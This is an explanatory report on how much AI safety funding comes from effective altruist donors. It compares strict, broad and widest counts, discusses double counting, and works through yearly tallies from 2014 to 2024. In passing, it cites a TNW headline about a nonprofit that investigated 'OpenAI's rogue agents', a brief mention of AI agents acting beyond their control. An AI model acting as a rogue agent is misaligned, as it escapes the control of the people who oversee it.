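# How Much AI Safety Funding Comes from Effective Altruist Donors

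## What is being counted, and who counts as an effective altruist donor

AI safety is research, policy work and training meant to reduce severe risks from advanced artificial intelligence. Most of its funding is commonly said to come from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Critics of AI regulation, such as David Sacks, who became the White House's AI adviser in 2025, and the writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt, emphasize this because a high share would suggest that alarm about AI is one small group's project. People who are themselves alarmed about AI also care how much of the money comes from EA, because it could affect the field's independence. Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement has grown too close to the AI companies.

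Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, traces EA to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to the most effective charities. A common example is the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes insecticide-treated bed nets. EA took up AI because of the further idea that money spent now can spare future people from harm. The Associated Press's *Billionaire Cari Tuna on why the organization she started will offer free advice* (2025) explains that this idea also leads to work on pandemics and nuclear war. The link with AI has made EA a political target. In September 2026 the US Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Forlini reads such attacks as an attempt to discredit worry about AI before it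 leads to legislation.

AI safety is narrower than concern about AI in general. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff distinguish it from AI ethics, which concentrates on bias, transparency and inequality. The two overlap, but AI safety focuses more on technical research and on catastrophes such as AI-enabled biological weapons or systems that escape human control.

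### Who gives the money

The largest stream comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, who created the foundation Good Ventures in 2011, according to Coefficient Giving's *Cari Tuna*. Good Ventures has no staff. It works through Coefficient Giving, which grew out of a partnership with the charity evaluator GiveWell and was called GiveWell Labs, then Open Philanthropy, before taking its current name in November 2025. Coefficient Giving's staff research causes, look for grantees and recommend grants, and Good Ventures pays for most of them. In Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, a 2026 interview, Tuna dates the first AI safety funding to 2015. She says the money now goes to finding out what the most capable systems can do, developing technical and policy safeguards, and bringing people into the field. Campos and Schiff date the dedicated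 AI programme to 2016 and say that Open Philanthropy quickly became the field's main grantmaker. The organisation has directed about $7 billion across all causes since 2014, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* (2026).

Other donors now give through Coefficient Giving. Tuna put their total at more than $200 million in 2025 and told the Associated Press that most of them do not belong to the EA community. So some of the money from the biggest "EA funder" comes from people outside EA. This probably makes little difference to the count for AI safety, since the outside money had gone mostly to global health.

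Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, gives mainly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which began in 2019. SFF runs rounds in which evaluators compare applications and recommend grants, and most of the money comes from Tallinn rather than from an endowment. Most of those grants go to reducing the risk that AI destroys humanity.

The FTX Future Fund operated from February 2022 until the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed that November. Its money came from companies owned by Sam Bankman-Fried, the exchange's founder.

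Several smaller bodies matter for the arithmetic:

- The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which started in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism, makes small grants, typically between $5,000 and $200,000, to individuals and new projects.
- Longview Philanthropy, founded in 2018, mostly advises wealthy donors on where to give, and also runs funds of its own.
- Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit dating from 2019 and formerly called Polaris Ventures, makes grants and also invests for profit.
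- The Future of Life Institute, co-founded by Tallinn and the physicist Max Tegmark, received $10 million from Elon Musk in 2015. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, later became a major donor.

Other funders are rarely called EA, such as Schmidt Sciences, which is funded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, and the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI.

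### The fraction and what moves it

The quantity in dispute is a fraction:

**share = EA money ÷ all AI safety money in the same period**

Its value depends on which donors count as EA, which work counts as AI safety, and whose spending goes into the total.

Reclassifying a donor changes the amount attributed to EA donors but not total AI safety funding. Counting Tallinn as an EA donor therefore raises the EA share by his full share of the total. Three ways of counting cover most of the positions people take.

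| Count | Whose money counts as EA money |
|---|---|
| Strict | Open Philanthropy/Coefficient Giving, the FTX Future Fund, LTFF, Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic Ventures and members of Giving What We Can |
| Broad | The strict list, plus Tallinn's giving, mostly through SFF |
| Widest | The broad list, plus the Future of Life Institute and Buterin |

Changing the definition of AI safety work changes both the numerator and the denominator of effective altruist donors' share, and published totals differ a good deal for this reason. Campos and Schiff put Open Philanthropy's grants to the field at $330 million by 2023, and the Associated Press put them at more than $580 million by November 2025. The difference is about $250 million over roughly two years, but Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) finds nearly $490 million in 2025 alone. Jacobin's figure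 is for "long-term and existential risk", a category that by its own account is overwhelmingly AI safety but can also include pandemic preparedness. Grants added late to the public database probably explain some of the remaining gap.

Individual grants can also be hard to classify. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI, then a little-known nonprofit laboratory, and the Associated Press includes the sum in its AI safety total. Campos and Schiff report that some people in the field think the grant did harm because it helped OpenAI speed up AI progress. Others reply that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere, and that the grant may have given Open Philanthropy some influence over OpenAI's approach to safety. Anyone who agrees with the critics has a reason to subtract the $30 million from both effective altruist safety funding and total safety funding. In April 2026 Tallinn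 said on Manifold, a podcast hosted by the physicist Steve Hsu, that the world was unlikely to be spending more than $1 billion a year on AI safety, but that the figure depends on "where you draw the line".

The choice of total can matter more than how AI safety or an EA donor is defined. EA money can be measured against philanthropy alone, or against a total that also includes spending by companies, universities and governments, as Stephen McAleese tries to do in his overview of the field's funding. If that additional spending equals the philanthropic total, including it halves the EA share. The share of philanthropy shows who funds the nonprofits, which is what most critics seem to have in mind. It shows little about who funds AI safety research as a whole, because a good deal of that research happens inside AI companies.

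Including companies also reopens the question of who counts as EA. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, calls Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, "basically an EA organization". On that view, Anthropic's safety budget should count toward EA funding as well as total funding, but even the widest count of EA funding excludes it.

### What the donors say about the label

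A donor's own word looks like the natural test of membership. Applied to these donors, it gives strange results.

Good Ventures states on its website, in an undated sentence, that Moskovitz and Tuna are organising the foundation "to adopt the principles of effective altruism". Moskovitz later wrote much less warmly about the movement. On 14 March 2025, on its online forum, he described the EA community as "often specifically alien to me and my values", and the next day he said he did not plan to take part in the forum any more. He was replying to Ozzie Gooen, a member of the movement, in the long-running thread *Ozzie Gooen's Quick takes* (Gooen, 2020). Gooen had the impression that Open Philanthropy pays for the large majority of EA activity but does not claim to be "highly EA", and that it treats its dealings with the community as transactions, worth funding when they yield, for example,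 people to hire for AI safety research. In an undated comment in the forum profile *Dustin Moskovitz*, Moskovitz wrote that he could not control the community's norms, "but I can control whether I fuel it."

Others still consider him an effective altruist. A New York Times article of 19 November 2026, which Jacobine (2026) excerpted in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, describes him as "deeply involved in the effective altruism movement". Tuna is harder to classify. In her 2026 interview with Stanford PACS, she says she looks for causes that are important, neglected and tractable, the standard EA test, but she never mentions EA. She told the Associated Press that there "isn't one right answer about how to do the most good", and she did not call herself an effective altruist in that interview either. Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving,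 said in September 2026 that the movement's name "definitely has a lot of baggage at this point", though he defended its goal.

A plain statement from Tallinn on whether he considers himself an effective altruist is hard to find. In Technologist's *Life after Skype*, an undated interview, he describes EA from the outside, as "a growing movement" many of whose members become interested in existential risk. He spoke at the movement's 2018 conference in San Francisco, and people in EA have called him one of their own. After the OpenAI board crisis in November 2023, he warned against relying on voluntary governance schemes motivated by EA. On Manifold, he explained how he came to AI risk without mentioning EA. He read the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the subject, emailed him, and was convinced after they met in 2009.

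Buterin has been the most explicit. In an interview released in July 2024 by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in EA, he said that in 2021 he "fully identified as EA". That year he received a windfall of Shiba tokens, a joke cryptocurrency, and gave much of it away. When interviewed, he still held what he called "the milder internet version" of EA, which he had picked up from blogs and GiveWell, and he contrasted it with an in-person Berkeley version that concentrates on AI. He also said that the largest share of his token gifts had gone to global public health. An effective altruist donor can evidently send most of a gift to causes other than AI safety.

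Bankman-Fried's place in the strict count rests on his ties to the movement. Torres, a harsh critic, recounts a 2012 lunch where Bankman-Fried met MacAskill, who became his moral adviser. Gooen notes that Bankman-Fried later sat on the board of the Centre for Effective Altruism and that FTX funded it. Buterin said that Bankman-Fried's rule-breaking and political spending were completely different from the EA he had absorbed.

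Classifying donors by how they describe themselves would nearly reverse the counts. Moskovitz, whose money makes up most of the strict count, has called the community alien to him, while Buterin, who is included only in the widest count, is the one on record with a clear "yes" to being an effective altruist. The counts make more sense as a description of institutions, based on who staffs a funder, what methods it uses, and which network of grantees it supports.

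Being an "EA funder" is a matter of degree, and people inside the movement have objected to tallies of EA money for this reason. Many kinds of foundations give to charities that effective altruists admire, and some of the methods EA is known for, such as testing aid programmes with randomised trials, are older than EA. A list of obvious EA funders may therefore miss much of the money that reaches EA-style work. Asking each recipient where its income came from would be better, but people who have considered this have found the data very hard to get.

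The history of AI safety blurs the boundary further. According to Campos and Schiff, two older groups were in the field before effective altruism. Transhumanists, who look forward to a "post-human" future, had close ties to the earliest research organisations, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded in 2000 under another name and which turned to AI risk in 2005. The rationalists, a subculture devoted to clearer thinking that gathered around the website LessWrong, emerged from those circles. A group of Oxford academics coined the term "effective altruism" only in 2011. EA's influence then grew, and around 2015 and 2016 power in the field shifted to people from the movement, backed by Open Philanthropy's money. Tallinn met Yudkowsky in the earlier period, which is a fair reason to leave him out of the strict count. The case for including him is that his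 grants have since gone to much the same field as Open Philanthropy's.

### Counting each dollar once

Funders give to other funders, so adding up all their grants counts some money twice. Suppose a foundation gives $10 million in a year, including $6 million directly to research groups and $4 million to a small fund, which passes all of it on to students. A donor with no EA ties gives the research groups another $10 million. The field has received $20 million, half of it from the foundation. Someone who adds up the three published grant lists will get $24 million, and if both the foundation and the small fund count as EA, the EA share will be $14 million, or 58%. If the small fund is counted as independent, the share drops to $10 million out of $24 million, or 42%. Counting every dollar at its original source, or every dollar at its final recipient, avoids this error.

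LTFF gets part of its budget from larger funders. Lightcone Commons, a grant programme announced in 2026, got its first money from Tallinn, Moskovitz, LTFF and others. A single dollar could therefore, in principle, appear on three funders' lists of grants before it reaches a researcher.

Tallies also mix up grants, promises and investments. Coefficient Giving's November 2025 award of $36,566,000 to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, was a grant. A large grant may cover several years, so a tally that counts all of it in the first year will make that year's funding look unusually high. The OpenAI Foundation's plan to spend at least $1 billion in 2026, which TNW reports, was a promise, and it covered other causes besides AI safety. Berger's estimate that AI wealth will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy is only a projection, and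 it depends on Anthropic and OpenAI selling shares to the public.

The fraction excludes investments in AI companies because a company can use the money for anything it does, including building more powerful models. An investor also owns part of the company and may get the money back many times over. Moskovitz and Tuna invested early in Anthropic, and Tallinn invested early in both Anthropic and DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory. Moskovitz says that he and Tuna invested "to promote safety, not racing", so one could argue that their investment was itself safety spending. The couple moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not profit personally from selling it, according to the Times article that Jacobine excerpted. By November 2026 the stake was worth billions of dollars. Only the money that the nonprofit, which their spokesman declined to name, gives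 to people working on AI safety counts as safety funding.

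## Funding up to the collapse of FTX in November 2022

The most quoted early estimates of AI safety funding are about $9 million for 2017 and about $40 million for 2019. They measure different things, so the difference between them doesn't show how much the field grew. Neither gives the share that came from effective altruist donors.

The $9 million figure for 2017 comes from the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), which added up the budgets of organisations that explicitly worked to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines. It covers company teams, nonprofits and universities, regardless of who funded them. By this measure, the field spent $1.75 million in 2014, $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016. The paper's forecast for 2017 was $10.5 million, but the $9 million figure seems to leave out a $1 million guess for the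 Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills.

The 2019 figure of $40 million comes from 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021). It averages Open Philanthropy's grants for 2017 to 2019, because the organisation often pays for three years or more at once, and adds part of the $30 million a year that 80,000 Hours guessed other EA donors were giving to long-term causes and to the movement itself. The figure excludes everyone who did not give "under the banner of effective altruism", so it does not show what share of all AI safety funding came from EA donors.

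In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord estimated that spending on reducing AI risk in 2020 was between $10 million and $50 million. This range is too wide to help calculate the EA share, because dividing $40 million by it gives anywhere from 80% to 400%.

Yearly totals also depend on when money is counted. The Centre for Effective Altruism tried to count it when the work happened, while most later tallies count it when the donor makes the grant. Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant of $30 million to OpenAI was nearly three times the forecast for the whole field's spending that year. In the same forecast, OpenAI's safety team accounts for $450,000, the cost of about one and a half researchers.

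### Who paid before 2017

In 2014 almost all AI safety work happened at two places, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. MIRI's lead donor in its early years was the investor Peter Thiel, according to Campos and Schiff.

In 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, nearly as much as the roughly $11.6 million the whole field spent from 2014 to 2016. The institute passed much of the money on to researchers, mainly at universities, who spent it from 2016 onwards. Open Philanthropy was still the smaller donor. By September 2016 it had given about $7.5 million in total to work on AI risk, according to *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*.

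EA donors probably supplied no more than about half of the $6.56 million in AI safety budgets for 2016. Safety teams at DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Brain cost about $1.6 million that year, and projects with research grants from the Future of Life Institute, which Musk largely funded, spent about $1.75 million. Together these made up half of the total. The EA share may have been much lower, since MIRI and the Oxford institute also had donors from outside the movement.

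This changed quickly in 2017. Besides its grant to OpenAI, Open Philanthropy gave $3.75 million to MIRI, and the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) opened. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* also records that Jaan Tallinn began funding grants by a new nonprofit, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, and that people who had grown rich from cryptocurrency made several donations to MIRI.

### McAleese's tally

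The most complete count for the following years is Stephen McAleese's *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* (2023), which he last updated in January 2025. He identified AI safety grants in the databases of Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), the FTX Future Fund and LTFF. He defines AI safety as research on risks from advanced AI, especially existential ones, and excludes work on jobs, fairness, privacy, ethics and disinformation.

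About half of LTFF's money came from Open Philanthropy. To avoid counting it twice, McAleese subtracts those grants from Open Philanthropy's total and counts them under LTFF. This choice doesn't change the EA share, because both funders are in the strict count. SFF has also given to LTFF, and the EA share does depend on which of those two is credited, because the money is Tallinn's, but the sums are small.

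He counts each grant in full in the year it was awarded, so his 2021 figure includes all of an $11 million, five-year grant to the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Totals over several years are therefore more reliable than single-year figures.

McAleese charts the yearly amounts, and his text gives each fund's running total and its figures for 2022 and 2023. The table therefore has a single column for everything up to the end of 2021, calculated roughly by subtracting those two years from the running total. For Open Philanthropy, this gives $336 million − $46 million − $73 million = $217 million.

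| Source | To the end of 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $217m | $73m |
| FTX Future Fund | $0 | $32m |
| LTFF | about $2m | $5m |
| SFF | about $16m | $7m |
| **Total of the four funds** | **$235m** | **$117m** |
| **Strict share** | **93%** | **94%** |
| **Broad share** | **100%** | **100%** |

The Open Philanthropy figure is fairly reliable. It is consistent with the $330 million by 2023 that Campos and Schiff report, although both numbers come from Open Philanthropy's own records. The SFF figure is less reliable because the 2023 version of the overview implies about $10 million up to 2021, while the later version implies about $16 million. Using the lower number would raise the strict share to 96%.

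The broad share in the bottom row of the table has to be 100%, because every fund in the tally is on the broad list. McAleese wrote that his analysis would be "focused on EA funds and top AI labs", and his first chart covered only what he called the main EA funds. The tally therefore doesn't show how much other donors gave. The strict share is only slightly more informative, since it amounts to a comparison between Tallinn and the rest.

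McAleese wanted to help researchers find funding and did not set out to measure effective altruism's share of it. He warns that his chart leaves out smaller funds, academic grants, many individual donors and company spending, so readers would be wrong to treat it as a complete count of the field's funding.

The strict share for 2022 would fall to half only if donors and institutions outside the strict count had provided another $103 million missing from the figures, on top of SFF's $7 million. McAleese guessed that the individual donors he could not track gave "probably at least $1m" a year, so they are unlikely to account for that much unless he missed something very large. Spending on company safety teams would account for part of it.

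### How much Tallinn gave

The tally almost certainly understates Tallinn's giving. SFF only began making grants in 2019, so his earlier gifts through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative are missing. He has also written, in an online discussion of SFF's published grants, that they leave out about half of his philanthropy.

The total also depends on which grants count as AI safety. SFF listed about $16 million in grants for all causes in 2022, and McAleese counts $7 million of that as AI safety. This share, under half, is low for a fund that mostly supports work on AI risk.

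If McAleese's $7 million is right and Tallinn gave another $7 million that isn't on the list, the strict share for 2022 falls from 94% to 89%. If all $16 million counts as AI safety and another $16 million went unlisted, the share falls to 77%. The second case is probably too generous, but it shows that the strict and broad counts for 2022 could differ by more than 20 percentage points, rather than the six in the table.

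### Large gifts from outside the funds

Including large individual gifts makes the total less circular. Besides Musk's $10 million, MIRI received two large cryptocurrency gifts in 2021: $15.6 million from an anonymous donor and $4 million from Vitalik Buterin. By comparison, MIRI's whole budget in 2016 was $1.75 million. The three gifts raise total funding up to the end of 2021 to about $265 million. It is not known whether the anonymous donor should count as EA. If that gift is counted as non-EA, the strict share falls from 93% to 83% and the broad share from 100% to 89%.

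McAleese's chart also includes a $25 million cryptocurrency gift to the Future of Life Institute. If that gift was made before 2022 and was separate from the much larger one described below, the strict share drops further, to 76%.

Open Philanthropy's total presumably includes its $30 million grant to OpenAI, but Campos and Schiff put the founding commitment from Musk, Thiel, Sam Altman and others at $1 billion. If Open Philanthropy's grant counts as AI safety funding, it is hard to see why a gift from Musk should not. If only a tenth of the $1 billion arrived, counting that $100 million would lower the strict share up to 2021 to 60%. Removing Open Philanthropy's $30 million instead leaves the share at 81%. Removing the grant seems better, because most of OpenAI's spending was not on safety research, but tallies that include the grant and ignore the other donors are inconsistent.

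In 2021, Buterin gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency worth $665 million, two and a half times everything else in the total up to that year. McAleese mentions the gift but leaves it out of his chart. The next table shows each share up to the end of 2021 with and without Buterin's gift. Musk's gift counts as non-EA throughout because the money was his, not the institute's.

| Treatment of the $665 million | Strict share | Broad share | Widest share |
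|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 83% | 89% | 90% |
| Included | 24% | 25% | 97% |

This single gift therefore determines whether the EA share is about a quarter or nearly all of the funding, depending on whether Buterin counts as an EA donor. For 2021 alone, the strict share with the gift included in the total was also at most 24%. Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants from all years up to then came to $217 million, and only part of that was granted in 2021.

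Leaving the gift out still seems the best choice for these years. The Future of Life Institute received the money but did not spend it in 2021, and it does not work only on AI. Good Ventures also held billions of dollars that it had not yet given away, and no tally includes that money until Open Philanthropy makes a grant. Treating both the same way would mean counting the institute's money when it is spent. One reader of McAleese's overview assumed that the institute could turn the tokens into about $300 million and spend it over ten years, or $30 million a year. Adding one year of that spending to the total up to 2021, as non-EA money, gives a strict share of 74% and a broad share of 80%. This relies on a guess about the pace of spending, but the correction is much smaller than the table suggests.

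### FTX in 2022

The FTX Future Fund opened in late February 2022. By its own count, it had made 262 grants and investments worth $132 million by June. Of these, 76 were for AI and totaled about $20 million, or 15% of the money. It had given more to biological risks ($30 million) and to effective altruism itself ($34 million).

The fund distributed more than half of its AI money through an experiment called regranting. It gave over 100 people budgets ranging from $100,000 to a few million dollars each and let them propose grants. Staff checked the proposals mainly for possible harms and conflicts of interest, usually within 72 hours. Regrantors had chosen about $11 million of the AI grants by June. Most of the rest came from an open call, which drew more than 1,700 applications, and from one $5 million award that the fund's staff chose.

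McAleese's figure of $32 million is higher because it runs to the start of August. He stopped there because FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November and recipients had to return many of the donations made after 11 August. He adds that even $32 million may be too high if the fund did not pay out everything it had awarded. Using $20 million instead lowers the strict share for 2022 only from 94% to 93%, and excluding all FTX money lowers it to 92%.

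FTX did change which donors supplied that share. Up to 2021, Open Philanthropy supplied 92% of the money from the four funds. In 2022 it supplied 62%, while the Future Fund supplied 27% in about five months of grants. Although the field looks equally dependent on EA in both periods, it depended less on one couple's fortune in 2022, and researchers could briefly turn to a second large EA donor.

*Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI*, published the month after the collapse, gives a much larger figure for FTX's support. It repeats a New York Times report that FTX had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI-related organisations. FTX spent $500 million of that on shares in Anthropic. The remaining $30 million or so matches the Future Fund's grants fairly well. Counting the whole $530 million as safety funding would make the field in 2022 about five times as large as in McAleese's tally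 and raise the strict share to 99%.

FTX's grants and its Anthropic investment also fared differently in the bankruptcy. Some grant recipients said anonymously that they feared FTX's creditors would try to reclaim money they had already received. The Anthropic shares, unlike the grants, were an asset the bankruptcy estate could sell. It sold them in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, well over twice what FTX had paid, and the proceeds went towards repaying creditors.

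The field probably lost more from grants that were never made than from grants that recipients had to return. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* estimates that funding across all the causes the Future Fund supported fell several hundred million dollars a year short of what people had expected before the collapse. If AI had kept its 15% share, AI safety would have lost roughly $30 million to $75 million a year. The top of that range is about what Open Philanthropy gave to AI safety in 2022. LTFF responded to the shortage by raising its standards at the end of the year. Under the new standards, it would have rejected 28% of the grants it had approved earlier in 2022.

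## 2023 and 2024: the share with companies, universities and governments included

With FTX gone, Open Philanthropy remained the largest donor to AI safety in 2023, followed by Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). According to *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, McAleese's tally of grant databases, Open Philanthropy gave $46 million that year, down from $73 million in 2022, while SFF gave $30 million, up from $7 million. SFF's $23 million increase offset about two-fifths of the combined $59 million that the field lost from Open Philanthropy and FTX.

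The change made Tallinn's classification matter much more. The strict share of the money from the main funds fell from 94% in 2022 to 63% in 2023.

### How much depended on Good Ventures

Benjamin Todd, in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* (2024), estimated that Good Ventures provided more than half of philanthropic AI safety funding. Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours and had just helped to recommend SFF's grants, so he was in a good position to know, but he doesn't show a calculation. His estimate fits McAleese's figures for 2023, in which 56% of philanthropic funding comes from Open Philanthropy.

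Todd wrote because Good Ventures had recently stopped funding several kinds of work. He lists Republican-leaning think tanks, outreach to high-school students, "post-alignment" causes such as digital sentience, and the rationality community, including LessWrong and MIRI. Other work was underfunded because foundations can't give to political campaigns, many think tanks outside the United States did not want to appear to be under American influence, and Open Philanthropy had struggled to hire people who could assess technical research.

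Todd guessed that many of these organisations could access only about a quarter of the available philanthropic money. If the rest all came from Good Ventures, its share was nearer 75% than 50%, though this may read too much into a guess.

Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, in *lukeprog's quick takes*, rejected the claim that Good Ventures avoided policy work "even slightly right of center". He confirmed that Good Ventures considered itself the wrong funder for some right-of-centre advocacy on AI.

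Recipients differ widely in how much they rely on EA donors. Todd estimates that organisations Good Ventures supports often get 80% of their money from it. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, received $4 million from Open Philanthropy in April 2023, but was getting nothing from it by the end of 2024. SFF gave $2.7 million to the center and its political arm that year. Whether organisations like this rely on EA money depends mostly on whether Tallinn counts as an EA donor.

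### The share in 2023

McAleese also estimated spending by companies and universities, so 2023 is a good year for testing how much the choice of total matters.

| Source | 2023, $ million | Counts as EA money |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | 46 | Strict and broad |
| SFF | 30 | Broad only |
| Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) | 4.3 | Strict and broad |
| Giving What We Can members | 1 | Strict and broad |
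| Other individuals | 1 | No |
| Company safety teams | 32 (range 19 to 54) | No |
| Universities and the US National Science Foundation | 11 | No |

The next table starts with philanthropy alone and adds the other sources one step at a time.

| What the total includes | Total | Strict share | Broad share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy alone | $82m | 62% | 99% |
| Plus company teams and universities | $125m | 41% | 65% |
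| Plus two industry grant funds | $145m | 35% | 56% |
| Plus the UK's £100 million taskforce | $270m | 19% | 30% |

The strict share for one year ranges from about a fifth to about three-fifths, depending on the total. But some rows are more believable than others.

The 99%, like the 100% for earlier years, is nearly circular because only $1 million in the philanthropic rows comes from donors outside the broad list. If donors outside the list gave another $20 million that McAleese missed, the broad share of philanthropy would fall to 79% and the strict share to 50%. Some of the missing money would instead raise the shares, because he also left out Longview Philanthropy, which is on the strict list. His reasons were that it was a smaller funder and that much of its money seemed to come from Open Philanthropy.

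Some money is also double counted, but this has little effect on the share. Open Philanthropy paid $5 million of the science foundation's $20 million safety programme for 2023 and 2024. Moving half of that $5 million to the EA side raises the strict share, with companies and universities in the total, from 41% to 43%. The $3.1 million that Open Philanthropy gave LTFF in 2023 is counted only once, under LTFF.

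The two industry funds, worth $10 million each, don't really belong in the 2023 total. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, announced its AI Safety Fund on 25 October, and OpenAI announced its Superalignment Fast Grants on 14 December. McAleese's later count for 2024 includes $3 million from the AI Safety Fund and $9.9 million from the Fast Grants. The $125 million total is therefore a better basis for the 2023 share than $145 million.

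### How McAleese estimated company spending

McAleese estimated what the companies' safety teams would cost if they were nonprofits. He multiplied the number of people on each team by the median salary, and then by two to cover benefits, payroll taxes, offices, travel and computing. The multiplier is a rule of thumb based on two nonprofits' tax returns, which showed total expenses of 1.6 times wages at MIRI and 3.3 times at Redwood Research.

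He guessed that Anthropic had 10 to 40 safety researchers, OpenAI and DeepMind 5 to 20 each, and Conjecture, a London start-up, 5 to 15. At about $600,000 per person, Anthropic accounts for roughly $15 million, nearly half of the $32 million total. The total could be anywhere from $19 million to $54 million, mainly because he didn't know the size of the teams. The strict share is 46% at the low end of that range and 35% at the high end.

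The estimate is more likely to be too low than too high. McAleese thought so too, because companies such as OpenAI probably spend much more on computing than nonprofits do. Using Redwood's multiplier of 3.3 for all four companies gives about $53 million and a strict share of 35%. His table also gives twice Anthropic's median salary of $360,000 as $600,000 instead of $720,000, but correcting this adds only about $3 million.

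Counting Anthropic's part of this money as EA money, as Torres's view implies, would raise the broad share from 65% to 77%.

### How much universities contribute

The university figure is much less reliable. Of the $11 million, $10 million is the science foundation's programme. The other $1 million is McAleese's "conservative" guess for everything else, for which his model gave a range of $220,000 to $64 million. At the top of that range, the strict share falls to 27% and the broad share to 43%.

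The range is so wide because people disagree about which academic work counts. Gavin Leech's *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020) argues that universities contribute about as much to AI safety as the EA movement does. Leech starts with an estimate of 84,000 to 103,000 academics working on AI, and then asks what fraction of their work is relevant to controlling very advanced systems:

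**relevant fraction = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)**

Here C is the fraction of AI research that tries to make systems more capable, and S is the fraction that tries to make present systems safe. CS is the fraction of capabilities work that also helps with present safety, and SL is the fraction of present safety work that also helps with advanced AI. Research on making a system's reasoning visible, for example, could serve all three purposes. Leech then discounts this work by 80%, assuming it is much less useful than work aimed directly at the problem.

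Leech cites a 2019 review that covered about 110 AI safety researchers, most of them in or near EA. If there were 90,000 academics, only 0.6% of their work would have to be relevant to match those 110 people, even with the discount above.

That number is not absurd. *The state of global AI safety research*, from ETO, a data project at Georgetown University, estimates that safety made up about 2% of AI research, or some 30,000 articles between 2017 and 2022. But ETO also counts work on algorithmic fairness and gender bias, which belongs to AI ethics.

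Critics of Leech's argument usually object that its discount is too small. One commenter gave the argument about a 30% chance of being roughly right, but thought that EA had done about 70% of the work when weighted by value. The commenter believed that research by people with other goals rarely helps with the core problems. Another pointed out that the same argument could be made about almost any cause, and that animal welfare research by many academics doesn't mean animal welfare is well funded.

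McAleese replied that he was "pretty sure" that EA funds pay for most of the academic groups that work explicitly on AI safety, such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. This is plausible, but Leech had deliberately left that center out and counted researchers in neighbouring fields, so both could be right.

McAleese's narrower approach seems better for calculating a funding share. A government grant to make image classifiers more reliable usually isn't meant to reduce severe risks, even if the results are useful. If such grants count, similar work inside companies should too, and the EA share would then be very small.

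### The UK's £100 million

The last row of the table adds about $125 million for the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the British government announced in April 2023. This promise is larger than all the philanthropy in the table, and including it halves both shares.

Counting all of the UK taskforce's £100 million as AI safety spending in 2023 is clearly wrong. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt* describes the money as start-up funding for a body that would build Britain's capability in foundation models faster. These are the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. HTN's *£100 million in funding for UK AI taskforce* adds that the government would invest the money in infrastructure for these models and in procurement for public services. Safety was one of the aims, and it became the main one when the taskforce turned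 into the AI Safety Institute.

The government did not say how many years the money would last. A reader of McAleese's overview, who was also unsure, entered $20 million in a projection for 2024. Adding $20 million instead of $125 million to the 2023 total gives a strict share of 31% and a broad share of 49%. Also leaving out the two industry funds, because they paid out later, raises the shares to 35% and 56%.

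Counting companies, universities and governments in the total, the strict share for 2023 was probably between a third and a half, unless the philanthropic figures are badly wrong. There is some evidence that the philanthropic figures for 2024 are badly wrong.

### How large was the total in 2024?

McAleese found $111.2 million in AI safety funding for 2024. Of this, $88.3 million was philanthropy:

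| Source | 2024, $ million |
|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | 63.6 |
| SFF | 13.2 |
| Future of Life Institute (estimate) | 5 |
| LTFF | 4 |
| Manifund, a crowdfunding platform | 1.5 |
| Other | 1 |
| **Philanthropy** | **88.3** |
| US National Science Foundation | 10 |
| OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants | 9.9 |
| Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund | 3 |
| **Total** | **111.2** |

Effective altruist donors gave 77% of philanthropic funding by the strict definition and 92% by the broad one. Adding the science foundation and the industry grants to the total lowers these shares to 61% and 73%. McAleese did not include company safety teams this time. If those teams again cost $32 million, including them lowers the shares further, to 47% and 56%.

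The gap between the strict and broad shares is much smaller than in 2023 because SFF gave less than half as much to AI safety. Open Philanthropy alone supplied 72% of the philanthropic money, which fits Todd's "more than half" and his guess that some groups could reach only a quarter of it.

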